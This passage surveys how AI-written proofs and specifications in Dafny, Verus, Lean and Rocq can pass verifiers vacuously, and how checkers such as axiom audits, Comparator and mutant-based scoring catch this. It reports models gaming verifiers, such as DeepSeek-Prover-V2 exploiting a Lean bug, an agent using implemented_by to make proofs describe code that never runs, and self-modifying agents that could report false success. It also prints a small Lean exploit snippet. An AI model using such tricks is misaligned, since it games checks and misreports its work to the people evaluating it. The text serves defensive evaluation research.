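A simple test for vacuous tasks is to run the verifier with an empty proof. The TLA-Verus pipeline does this and removes any task that verifies. It removed 145 of the 6,070 tasks that a conventional program had translated, and 1,235 of the 13,608 that language models had translated and judged provable. But an empty proof can also succeed because the solver can prove the statement without help. Dafny verified 99 of the 244 test problems in miniF2F-Dafny this way, including one from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad.

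A more informative check is to have the verifier try to prove `false` at the start of the method. If the verifier succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other. If it fails, they may be consistent, or the solver may not have found the contradiction.

### What Dafny can warn about

Dafny's `warn-contradictory-assumptions` option reports proofs that rest on a contradiction (Dafny blog, 2023). *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* explains the method behind this kind of analysis. The solver proves a goal G by showing that the assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ and the negated goal ¬G cannot all be true. It can also return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of these statements that cannot all be true. If the core does not include ¬G, the assumptions contradict each other and the proof does not depend on G.

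For the version of `Max` with the impossible precondition, the statements are a < b, b < a, c = 0 and the negation of the postcondition. The first two contradict each other, so they form a core. Because this core does not contain the negated postcondition, the proof is vacuous.

The same information can expose a postcondition that is always true, such as `c >= a || c < a`. Its negation is impossible by itself, so the core contains nothing from the method's body. Dafny can identify code that verification did not use, although the 2023 post describes this as more manual. A second option, `warn-redundant-assumptions`, reports unnecessary assumptions, such as a `requires` clause that no proof uses.

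The assumptions can be inconsistent even when there is no warning. Suppose `Max` had the impossible precondition but a correct body. The solver might prove the postconditions from the body without using the contradiction, which would then not appear in the core.

The option can also flag legitimate proofs by contradiction. According to Dafny's release notes, a programmer can put the attribute `{:contradiction}` on an assertion to mark the contradiction as intentional and silence the warning. A model could do the same, so a guard that relies on these warnings should also check for the attribute. AxDafny's pattern filter does not ban it.

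The `dafny audit` command, listed in the Dafny reference manual, reports the places where a program depends on something unproved, such as an `assume` statement or an axiom. A reviewer can then examine these assumptions, but the command does not establish whether they are true or consistent with one another.

Older versions of Dafny had a stricter option, `/noCheating:1`. Debian's manual page for Dafny 2.3.0 says this option treats every assumption as an assertion that Dafny must prove. With this setting, `assume false` would normally fail and a provable `assume` would pass, but Dafny would also reject any true assumption that the solver could not prove.

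### Assumptions that belong in the program

miniF2F-Dafny includes axioms because its problems need mathematics that Dafny lacks. One file of about 300 lines defines basic concepts such as sums and logarithms, and another states 108 standard facts as lemmas without proof. Bakšys and colleagues could have proved these facts, but they wanted to test whether models could use them. Banning `{:axiom}` everywhere would make the benchmark unusable.

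Their validator instead allows warnings about axioms in the two library files but rejects any warning from the file that contains the model's solution. It also rejects any new `assume` or `{:axiom}`. The model may add postconditions but must keep the preconditions exactly as they were. This avoids the flaw in AxDafny's clause check, which lets the proposer add preconditions. Bakšys and colleagues report that weaker evaluation scripts for other benchmarks, including DafnyBench, let such changes through.

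Separating files works when the task's author supplies all the legitimate assumptions, but not when an agent needs to make temporary ones of its own. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) used Claude to verify a doubly linked list, in which each element points to the ones before and after it. Claude's proof at first contained 75 `assume` statements, each marking a fact still to be proved. Over several phases the number fell to 11, all concerning the same missing connection between the chain of elements and the abstract list it represents.

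A filter that banned every `assume` would have rejected all of these versions, even though the last was a real improvement and its remaining assumptions showed where the work was incomplete. Verus's summary did not make clear that the work was incomplete, because it reported 45 functions verified and no errors while the 11 assumptions were still in place.

The researchers then wrote reusable instructions for verifying such lists and tried them with several models and versions of the list:

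| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array index, run 1 | Codex 5.2 | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array index, run 2 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Array index, run 3 | Claude 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Array index, run 4 | Claude 4.6 | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
| Rust standard library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 762 |

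These single runs are too few to rank the models, but they show why counting `assume` statements can mislead. The standard-library version has none, like the two complete proofs by Claude 4.8. But it treats every operation that touches the list's pointers as trusted, so Antoneac and colleagues warn that it cannot reveal bugs in the implementation. Some trust is reasonable here because the list code is part of Rust's standard library, which the researchers did not write and Verus could not fully analyze.

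The location of an assumption also matters. In the fourth array run, Claude 4.6 marked `link`, the function that connects neighboring elements, as `external_body`. Most operations that change the list depend on `link`, so trusting it left the most important part of the proof unchecked, even though it added only one assumption.

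## Does a proof kernel make such screening unnecessary in Lean and Rocq?

Verus can report that every function verified while assumptions remain in the code, as happened with the linked list in the previous section. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel can recheck a finished proof object on another computer, and a single command lists the axioms the proof depends on. This audit makes many text searches for bypasses unnecessary. But an evaluation has to run the audit on the right theorem, and a model can still exploit anything besides the kernel that the evaluation relies on.

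### Listing the axioms behind a proof

The law of excluded middle holds that every proposition is either true or false. Here are two attempts to prove it in Lean, followed by the audit commands:

```
theorem honest (p : Prop) : p ∨ ¬p := Classical.em p
theorem unfinished (p : Prop) : p ∨ ¬p := by sorry

#print axioms honest
#print axioms unfinished
```

The first theorem uses a proof from Lean's library, and the second leaves the proof out. Lean compiles both, with a warning about the second, but the audit distinguishes them:

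```
'honest' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
'unfinished' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The three axioms behind `honest` are the standard axioms of Lean's logic. `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type that has one. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient type that groups them together. Ordinary mathematics needs all three, so evaluators allow them. `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, supplies a proof of anything. If a model declared its own axiom and used it in a proof, that axiom would appear in the list too.

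Lean works out the list of axioms from the finished proof and all the lemmas it uses, so the audit still detects `sorry` when it is hidden in a macro or given another name, as in the Verus examples. The audit also doesn't reject a proof just because the word `sorry` occurs in a comment. Rocq has an equivalent command, `Print Assumptions`.

### A theorem that never reached the kernel

An evaluation that skips the audit and checks only for errors and warnings when Lean compiles a file is unsafe, as a bug in Lean showed in 2025. The bug involved `apply?`, a search tactic (a tactic is a command that constructs part of a proof).

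Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, explain how the bug worked in versions before 4.20.0:

1. `apply?` filled a gap in the proof with an internal `sorry` but did not log an error.
2. Another part of the proof caused a mismatch between universe levels, which Lean assigns to types to prevent logical paradoxes.
3. Lean stopped processing the theorem before sending it to the kernel.
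4. Because Lean never added the theorem, it never printed the usual warning about `sorry`, and the file appeared to compile without errors.

The kernel never received a false proof, so it did not accept one. The evaluation counted the theorem as checked by the kernel because there were no error messages.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a family of language models trained with reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, benefited from this bug in at least three claimed solutions. One was for a problem in miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The other two were for problems in PutnamBench, which draws on a competition for university students, and came from the 7-billion-parameter model.

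One PutnamBench problem concerns an n × n matrix whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are orthogonal. The model has to prove that ab ≤ n whenever a block of a rows and b columns contains only 1s. It restated the given bounds a ≤ n and b ≤ n and left the remaining step to `apply?`. Those bounds alone don't imply the result, since n = 4 and a = b = 3 satisfy them but give ab = 9. The proof never used the orthogonality of the rows, which the result depends on.

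The proof also passed both sides of the inequality through `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a possibly infinite set to a natural number. The conversion served no mathematical purpose, but it introduced the universe levels that triggered the bug.

*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) originally reported that its 671-billion-parameter model had solved 49 of PutnamBench's 658 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model had solved another 13, raising the total to 62. The paper presented these extra solutions as an unexpected skill acquired through reinforcement learning.

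Lean users soon became suspicious. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Jason Rute pointed out that combining `apply?` with `Cardinal.toNat`, reportedly common in the small model's proofs, could trigger the bug. He asked the developers to recheck every claimed solution and expected the miniF2F score to drop by only one problem. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at the research organization Epoch AI, raising similar concerns about the PutnamBench proofs.

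The large model's PutnamBench score seems to have changed. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, a paper about a competing model, lists it as 47 instead of 49. The difference may be a correction for the bug, but the two documented exploits came from the small model, so they cannot explain it by themselves. It is unclear how many of the small model's 13 extra solutions were real.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained with reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that increases their reward. The model's repeated use of an irrelevant function makes it plausible that training reinforced the trick here. But this evidence is weaker than that from Helff and colleagues' train experiment, because nobody trained a second copy of the model with a corrected version of Lean.

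An axiom audit would have revealed the problem, because asking for the axioms behind the matrix theorem would have produced an error that no theorem with that name existed. Updating Lean fixes this bug, but independent checks are still needed. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, present in every stable version up to 4.33.1, that made a bogus proof appear checked.

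### Trusting the compiler

Some statements can be settled by calculation, such as a claim about each of the 58 characters in an alphabet. Lean's `decide` tactic makes the kernel do the calculation. This can be slow, because the kernel is designed to be simple. The `native_decide` tactic instead compiles the calculation to machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the answer without checking it.

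Anyone who accepts such a proof must trust Lean's entire compiler as well as its kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that compiler bugs have led to proofs of `False`. A model can also make the compiled code differ from the definition in the proof, using an attribute called `implemented_by`:

```
def yes : Bool := true

@[implemented_by yes]
def no : Bool := false

theorem wrong : no = true := by native_decide
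```

In Lean's logic, `no` is defined as `false`. The attribute makes compiled code run `yes` instead, so the calculation returns `true` and `native_decide` accepts a theorem that is false by definition. Programmers usually use the attribute to replace a definition that is easy to reason about with a faster one, but Lean does not check that the two agree.

The audit detects `native_decide` because proofs that use it depend on an additional axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`. An evaluation that allows only the three standard axioms will reject the false theorem above, along with every legitimate proof that uses the tactic.

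### Checking a proof from an untrusted author

A language model that controls its own computer could alter the copy of Lean that runs the audit. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) had to guard against this because it gave models shell access and asked them to prove or disprove 492 open conjectures about integer sequences. The evaluation used SafeVerify, an open-source checker, and split the work among three containers, which are isolated environments, with no network access.

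1. The model worked in the first container. Only its Lean source file left this container, so tampering with the local copy of Lean had no effect on the result.
2. The second container, which had a clean copy of Lean, compiled the source file.
3. The third container compiled a trusted copy of the conjecture.
4. SafeVerify then compared the two compiled files. Each declaration in the trusted file had to appear in the submission with the same name, kind and type. In Lean, a theorem's type is its statement, so the model could not prove a different theorem.
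5. SafeVerify also required the definitions to match, except where the trusted file had a `sorry` for the model to fill in.
6. Finally, it replayed every submitted declaration through a fresh kernel and rejected any axiom other than the standard three.

The evaluation compiles the proof in one container and checks it in another because a Lean file can run arbitrary code during compilation. In a shared container, the submitted file could alter the checker or its verdict. Replaying the proof is necessary because a Lean program can insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel.

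Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, used a newer tool, Comparator, to check solutions to 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, maintains Comparator. The model worked in one container, and Comparator ran in another with a clean copy of Lean. Comparator compiled the submission inside an additional sandbox, which restricted where the submission's code could write files, and produced its verdict outside that sandbox.

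Its checks resemble SafeVerify's, and each blocks a different kind of cheating:

| What a submission might try | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Altering the local copy of Lean or its library | Only the source file leaves the model's container |
| Running code during compilation to change the verdict | The sandbox |
| Proving a different theorem | Comparison with the trusted statement |
| Redefining a term used in the theorem | Comparison of every declaration the statement depends on |
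| Using `sorry`, a new axiom or `native_decide` | The list of permitted axioms |
| Inserting a theorem the kernel has not checked | Replay through the kernel |

The evaluation still relies on the kernel, Comparator and the sandbox working correctly. According to the *Comparator* page on Reservoir, Lean's package directory, users can also have Comparator check the proof with nanoda, a separate kernel. A false proof would then have to pass both kernels.

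In December 2025, Rute described Comparator as a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). By February 2026, in another *Zulip Chat Archive* thread, Johan Commelin was calling it the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs.

Adamczewski used Comparator to recheck all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions to *OEIS Open*. SafeVerify had accepted 147. Comparator confirmed 142 of them and rejected the other five, which were for conjectures with an unusual defect in their Lean statements. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources, for a total of 144. The close agreement is good evidence that neither tool often makes mistakes of its own, but both rely on Lean's kernel, so an error there could affect both.

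Even a rare false acceptance would matter on the Erdős problems, because one bad proof would have made up half of the best result. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or two problems out of 68, and the four other systems scored zero.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend strict checkers but list the `apply?` bug among the problems that Comparator does not address. That seems too pessimistic for the proofs described above, because Comparator has to find the required theorem in the compiled submission, and the bug left that theorem out.

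### Rocq, and agents that rewrite their own code

Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge (2026), in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface*, used similar checks while a language model designed tools to help other models prove theorems in Rocq. Their program first checks that the start of the file, including the imports and the theorem's statement, is unchanged. It then searches the model's text for axioms, unfinished proofs and extra imports, which could hide a changed definition. If it finds none, it recompiles the file alone in a clean directory and uses `Print Assumptions` to compare the proof's axioms with a list from Rocq's standard library.

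The ban on imports also blocked honest proofs, because some of Rocq's standard automation, such as the `lia` tactic for integer arithmetic, requires an extra import. Viennot and colleagues solved this by loading such tactics in advance. Across 488 attempts at miniF2F problems, the change produced 99 new successes and five new failures. Some of the gain may have come from models that would not otherwise have tried these tactics, but the result shows that an overly strict rule can prevent many successful proofs.

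The researchers also gave agents larger projects described in ordinary language. The agents wrote their own definitions and lemmas, so there was no original theorem to compare with the result. The program rebuilt each project in an isolated directory, compiled a set of tests against it and audited the assumptions behind each test. This prevents an agent from passing a test with an axiom, but properties that the tests do not cover remain unchecked.

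*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can rewrite their own prompts, tools and method of searching for proofs. Such an agent could rewrite itself to report success every time, so the scoring program ignores its reports. The program takes only the body of the proof, attaches it to the original theorem and checks the result with a protected copy of Lean. It also rejects proof bodies that contain top-level commands, which an agent could use to start a different theorem. The agents' code runs in separate processes on a copy of their files, and the system reverts or rejects any change to the scoring program.

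### Checking a whole repository

These checks all concern proofs, but software also has to run, and Lean's `implemented_by` attribute can make the code that runs differ from the definitions used in the proofs. Reservoir's page on SafeVerify warns that the tool does not check for this attribute and suggests searching the source file for it.

Ye, Lou and colleagues encountered this problem when they built the benchmark in *Vero* (2026), which consists of 43 software projects in Lean. The projects contain 2,705 specifications, translated from verified programs in other languages or written for existing Python libraries. In the main task, an agent has to write the code for each project and prove that it meets every specification. In an easier version, the agent is given the code and writes only the proofs.

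The agent can edit anything in its own copy of the project, but the grader inserts only the text from marked slots into the original files, as in the vericoding benchmark. This restores any specification the agent weakened or theorem it deleted.

This method makes attempts to weaken a specification harmless but also hard to count. If an agent proved a weaker version, its proof would usually fail to compile against the original, and the grader would record a build failure. Build failures accounted for a third of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to prove at its highest reasoning effort, but this figure does not distinguish attempts to cheat from ordinary mistakes.

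After compilation, the grader checks which axioms each theorem depends on. This check rejected 368 results, about 1.7% of the total from four model configurations on both versions of the task. Nearly two thirds of the rejections came from four projects that involve large but finite calculations, and most were due to `native_decide`.

Many of these 368 rejections probably reflect how strict the rule is rather than cheating, so the total would greatly overstate the number of dishonest proofs. In a project for Base58, a way of writing data with 58 letters and digits, GPT-5.5 had to prove that converting a number to a character and back returns the original number. It used `native_decide` to check all 58 cases. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is true and the tactic is legitimate, but require the kernel to check every proof. In that run, 28 of the project's 53 specifications failed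 for this reason.

### Proofs about code that never runs

Some tricks use only permitted axioms. In Lean, the meaning of a symbol such as ≤ depends on a declaration for the type of data involved. An agent could declare that ≤ on decimal numbers is always true, and any list of decimals would then count as sorted. If the agent also gave this declaration a high priority, Lean would use it in place of the standard meaning, even in specifications the agent had not edited.

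Vero's grader looks for declarations that ignore their inputs or override a standard meaning. It automatically rejects those that do both. If a declaration does only one, a language model reads the surrounding code and decides whether the declaration is legitimate.

During the benchmark's development, Ye and colleagues found a more serious trick in a project for finding the minimum-cost path through a network. An agent defined the required function as "a number that is the minimum cost, if one exists". Lean allows this definition because `Classical.choice` can pick a number without a way to calculate it. Proving that the function returns the minimum cost is then trivial, because that is its definition. The agent also wrote a real path-finding algorithm and used `implemented_by` to make the compiler run it instead.

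The program gave the same answers as the reference implementation on 20,440 generated networks. But the proofs were only about the definition, not the algorithm, so they would all still pass if the algorithm had a bug that appeared only on unusual networks.

A stronger specification would not help, because the agent could define the function as whatever satisfies it. Ye and colleagues therefore changed the grader to fail the whole run if `implemented_by` is used in any file where agents write code. The kernel cannot replace this simple text check, because the attribute affects only the compiled program.

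### What the audit cannot check

A proof can pass every check described so far even if its theorem doesn't express what the author meant. The kernel confirms that the theorem follows from three accepted axioms, and the other checks confirm that it matches the trusted copy and that the proof is about the code that runs.

In one FormalMath problem, a model has to prove that every number of the form a² + 1 also has the form b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers, and that the second set contains at least one additional number. This is true, because b² − 4b + 5 equals (b − 2)² + 1. The Lean version uses natural numbers, for which Lean replaces any negative difference with zero. When b is 1, the expression should equal 2, but Lean calculates 1 − 4 as 0 and gets 5:

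| | Values |
|---|---|
| a² + 1 | 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
| b² − 4b + 5, as intended | 1, 2, 5, 10, 17, … |
| b² − 4b + 5, in Lean | 5, 10, 17, … |

The number 2 is missing from the last row, so the Lean theorem is false. No prover can solve it without a proof bypass, and the benchmark will count that as the prover's failure.

Other mistakes make a problem too easy. Harmonic's Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, solved a Lean version of Erdős Problem 124 that was weaker than the question Erdős intended. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, Thomas Zhu described a miniF2F problem with an incorrect Lean statement that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 appeared to have exploited.

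Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and confirmed 398 defects, such as false theorems and contradictory assumptions. The total includes some duplicates because the versions overlap. Half of the defects were unsound axioms in one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom audit would flag any proof that used these axioms, but it would miss a contradiction among a theorem's own assumptions.

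Vero lets an agent submit a proof that specifications are impossible to satisfy, which the kernel checks like any other proof. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues used this and related checks to find and repair 38 defective specifications in nine projects. For example, one specification required a function to accept the equals sign as padding, while another required the same function to reject a range of characters that included it. The researchers had missed this conflict when they reviewed the specifications by hand.

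This method does not work for weak specifications, because a program can satisfy them. In a Vero project about assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, the reference code used the Hungarian algorithm, which is efficient but complicated. Three of the four model configurations instead each wrote a program that tries every possible assignment, and proved that it met all 19 specifications. As in AxDafny's benchmark, no specification limited the running time, even though 20 workers and 20 jobs have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible assignments.

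## Can a specification be shown to be too weak by testing it?

A weak specification accepts some wrong results, so a tester can look for weakness by checking whether the specification rejects a chosen wrong result. The test needs only an input and an output, whereas the exploit model in AlphaVerus has to write a whole program that meets the specification. The test can therefore show that a specification is too weak even when no trivial program satisfies it.

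### Vacuity in hardware verification

Hardware engineers encountered vacuous specifications long before language models began writing them. These engineers use model checking, in which a program explores every state a design can reach and checks that a formula holds throughout. In a standard example of a vacuous result, a circuit is required to eventually acknowledge every request. If the model of the circuit's surroundings never produces a request, the requirement holds even when the circuit cannot acknowledge anything.

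Beer and colleagues introduced vacuity detection, an automatic check for formulas that are trivially valid. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) quotes their report from hardware verification at IBM, where typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first runs on a design. They reported that each of these formulas pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment. The figure comes from one company, so it may not hold for other projects.

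Vacuity detection replaces part of a formula and repeats the verification. For example, a requirement about what happens after every request might be changed to "after every request, something impossible happens", which can hold only if there are no requests. If the model checker accepts the altered formula, the original was true only because there were no requests.

IronSpec, a tool for testing software specifications, also alters the specification and verifies the code again. For example, the first postcondition of the `Max` method from the first section requires the result to be at least as large as each input. If that is the only postcondition, adding the condition that the result equals one of the inputs makes the specification stronger, and the code still verifies. This suggests that the original specification left something out, although a person has to decide whether the omission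 was deliberate.

A mutant is an altered version of a specification or a program. Researchers who test specifications written by language models mostly alter the program or its output rather than the specification.

### Two scores for a postcondition

In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) score specifications in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which adds preconditions and postconditions to Java methods. For each method, they run a reference implementation to collect pairs of an input i and its correct output o. They then change each o to produce up to five output mutants, which are wrong outputs for the same input. For an integer o, the mutants are o − 2, o − 1, o + 1, o + 2 and 0, excluding any equal to o.

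Two scores describe the postcondition:

post-correctness = correct pairs (i, o) it accepts / correct pairs checked

post-completeness = mutant pairs (i, o′) it rejects / mutant pairs checked

For example, suppose the correct pairs for `Max` are `Max(3, 5) = 5` and `Max(-2, -4) = -2`. The mutants of 5 are 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7. The mutants of −2 are −4, −3, −1 and 0. There are only four because −2 + 2 is also 0.

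| Postcondition | Post-correctness | Mutants of 5 it rejects | Mutants of −2 it rejects | Post-completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 2/2 = 1 | None | None | 0/9 = 0 |
| Result at least as large as each input | 2/2 = 1 | 0, 3, 4 | −4, −3 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |
| Full specification | 2/2 = 1 | All five | All four | 9/9 = 1 |

The three have the same post-correctness, but ranking them by post-completeness gives the same order a person would. Neither score is enough alone. The postcondition `ensures false` has a post-completeness of 1 because it rejects every mutant, but it also rejects every correct output.

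The score of 0.56 depends heavily on the choice of mutants. The postcondition in the middle row accepts every number above the maximum, so it would score 0 if all the mutants were larger than the maximum and 1 if they were all smaller.

### Checking a pair without running the method

Spec-Harness replaces the method's body with a stub that fixes one input and one output. It then uses OpenJML, a verifier for Java, to try to prove that the specification accepts the pair and, separately, that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds within the time limit, the pair does not count towards the score. Spec-Harness therefore never treats a failed proof as evidence of a strong specification, whereas AxDafny's placeholder tests can.

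Preconditions need separate treatment. A postcondition applies only to inputs that the precondition allows, so Spec-Harness checks the implication

pre(i) → post(i, o)

If `Max` has the impossible precondition from the first section, its specification accepts every correct pair and every mutant. Its post-correctness is then 1 and its post-completeness is 0, even if the postcondition is perfect. To show where the fault lies, Spec-Harness also measures the share of valid inputs that the precondition allows, which is 0 here. A fourth score measures the share of invalid inputs that the precondition rejects, using inputs that make the reference implementation fail.

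A specification can be too strict and too weak at once. In one example, a Java method swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. A language model wrote a specification for it whose precondition excludes characters such as `+` and `~`, which the method handles correctly. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some uppercase letter, so it allows `b` to become `Q`. OpenJML verified the method against this specification. Fixing the specification means loosening the precondition and tightening the postcondition, and a single overall score could not show that both changes are needed.

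### What verified specifications score

Misu and colleagues collected 14,936 specifications that OpenJML had accepted. Most came from six language models, and the rest came from two older tools that don't use them. Spec-Harness gave zero on every score to the 22.7% of specifications that had no postcondition and the 5.6% that came with altered code. Only 35.6% of the verified specifications scored at least 0.75 on both post-correctness and post-completeness. Another 18.9% accepted every correct output checked but rejected fewer than a quarter of the mutants.

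Houdini, one of the older tools, had the highest verification rate, at 94.2% of the 120 methods in SpecGenBench, but its specifications reached 0.75 on both scores for only 2% of those methods. Houdini starts with many candidate clauses and deletes those that the verifier disproves. The verifier assumes that preconditions hold, so it can't disprove them, and contradictory ones accumulate. Among Houdini's verified specifications that had a postcondition, 90.7% had a precondition that rejected every valid input. Filtering by verifier acceptance was therefore enough to produce vacuous specifications, even without a model exploiting the verifier.

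To validate the scores, two doctoral students rated 100 of the specifications without seeing their scores. Their overall judgment matched the 0.75 threshold in 67 cases. Most of the disagreements involved preconditions that rejected valid inputs, which the threshold does not test directly. Spec-Harness can also score a good specification too low, because OpenJML's arithmetic ignores overflow and rounding, and the stubs cannot represent an array that a method changes in place. The 35.6% is therefore only a rough estimate of the share of specifications that were adequate.

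The scores were more useful as feedback. Misu and colleagues gave coding agents a command that reported all four scores, then tested the finished specifications on inputs the agents had not seen. With the command, OpenAI's Codex reached the threshold on 75% of SpecGenBench tasks, up from 60%, and on 41% of a sample of FormalBench tasks, up from 25%. Anthropic's Claude Code improved only from 23% to 28% on the FormalBench sample, and the share of its specifications that verified fell from 68% to 45%. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per task.

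### Changing the program instead of the output

FormalBench's own completeness score counts how often verification fails on mutants, which are copies of the method with small faults introduced. On the 55 student-rated specifications that have this score, its correlation with the students' completeness ratings was 0.72, compared with 0.45 for post-completeness. However, the postcondition rejected the mutant in only 27% of the verification failures. The rest were timeouts or unrelated failures in the mutant's code, so the score is a poor guide to what needs repair.

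*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) avoids the verifier's timeouts by checking postconditions while each program runs. The benchmark contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. Some mutants come from fixed rules, such as changing a comparison, and a language model writes others by replacing single lines. Each mutant must fail the project's own tests, which ensures that it contains a real fault. Zhang and Zhai call a set of postconditions correct if it holds throughout those tests, and complete if it also fails on every mutant.

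On a single attempt, GPT-5 wrote a correct set 48.3% of the time and a complete one 25.5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a correct set more often (62.9%) but a complete one less often (20.7%). A set counts as complete only if it rules out every mutant, and there are about 24 per method, so the completeness rates are not comparable with the share of specifications that reached 0.75 in Spec-Harness.

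Zhang and Zhai also inspected 50 cases in which a correct set of postconditions missed a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the returned value too weakly, often checking only its type, its rough range or a special case. Over a third of the 50 involved a simple value such as a number. In another 16%, the postconditions left part of an object's stored data unconstrained.

Program mutants can miss a weakness that output mutants would reveal. The body of `Max` is:

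```
if a > b { c := a; } else { c := b; }
```

Suppose a program returns the larger of two inputs, and every mutant changes only its condition, for instance to `a < b` or `true`. Each mutant still returns one of the inputs, so any wrong result is smaller than the other input. The weak postcondition "at least as large as each input" therefore rejects every faulty mutant and appears complete, but it would still accept a program that returned a number larger than both inputs.

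POSTCONDBENCH's scores change little when it uses fewer mutants. GPT-5's completeness was 26.2% with a random 80% of them and 25.5% with all of them. This shows that more mutants of the same kinds would make little difference, but not that those kinds cover the mistakes that matter.

### Wrong answers from real programs

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found wrong answers that real programs had produced instead of inventing mutants. They built a benchmark of 581 tasks from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions. Participants there can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to break it. Each hack provides one or more tests of a specification:

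- If Codeforces rejects the input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. Otherwise, the precondition should accept it.
- If the input is valid and the rival's program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer.
- If the program survives the hack with a correct answer, the postcondition should accept it.

The hacks and the site's official tests together provide an average of 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs per task, along with about 80 valid inputs and 78 correct outputs.

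A specification in Verus is a logical formula that normally cannot run. The Verus feature `exec_spec` translates some formulas into Rust code, and Agarwal and colleagues extended it to cover more of them. For example, a statement about every position in a list can become a loop over those positions. The evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects a test case, and runs the translated code if neither proof succeeds.

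One example task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. A weak postcondition requires only that the number appear at the returned position. For the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the target 20, it accepts position 3, although the right answer is 1, counting from zero. A test with position 3 exposes this weakness, which a test with the right answer would never do.

The models could see three sample tests for each task, all of them correct cases. The evaluation also used hidden tests:

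| Model | Passed all correct cases | Passed all tests, including wrong cases |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open-weight models | 24.8–31.8% | 21.5–25.5% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications that handled every correct case also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. When the model wrote a wrong specification, it usually still understood the problem well enough to solve it. Of 187 such problems with a single right answer, it solved 153 in Python. It was worse at finding its own mistakes. When Agarwal and colleagues asked it to judge its specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that compiled but failed a test.

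### Using the tests as a reward

An evaluation finds weak specifications after a model has written them. *SpecRL* uses similar tests during training to discourage the model from writing them at all. The model receives a Dafny program without annotations and adds a specification and proof hints. Its reward has four parts:

- 0.05 for output that contains a Dafny program
- 0.15 if the program compiles
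- 0.30 if it verifies
- up to 0.50 for the share of output mutants the specification rejects, provided the program verifies

A language model proposes inputs, and the researchers run the original program on them to get the correct outputs. The model then proposes wrong outputs that a weak specification might accept.

One program returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. The weak specification below covers only non-empty arrays and requires the result to be at least as large as every element. The stronger one has no precondition and also requires the result for a non-empty array to be one of the array's elements.

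| Input | Correct output | Mutant | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

If both verify, the weak specification earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 0.625 and the stronger one earns 0.875. The stronger specification still doesn't usefully cover an empty array, so the model can earn more by adding that case.

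The same weak specification would score higher under Spec-Harness's rule for making mutants. For the array 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the specification would reject the mutants 0, 3 and 4 and accept 6 and 7, for a score of 0.6 instead of 0.25. Completeness scores are therefore comparable only when they come from the same tests.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and tested them on 232 Dafny programs from programming contests that were not in the training data. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average share of mutants rejected on a single attempt rose from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the share of programs verified nearly doubled to 10.4%. With eight attempts, verification rose from 11.2% to 16.8% and mutant rejection from 21.4% to 27.0%. The abstract reports these gains as relative improvements of 49.96% and 26.46%. Most of the model's specifications were still unusable.

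Training a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, without parts of the reward showed why both kinds of check are necessary. Without the reward for rejecting mutants, the rejection rate fell from 22.2% to 19.1%. Without the reward for verification, the rejection rate rose to 29.4%, but fewer programs verified than before reinforcement learning began. The model had learned to reject more outputs by writing specifications that Dafny could not prove, of which `ensures false` is the extreme case.

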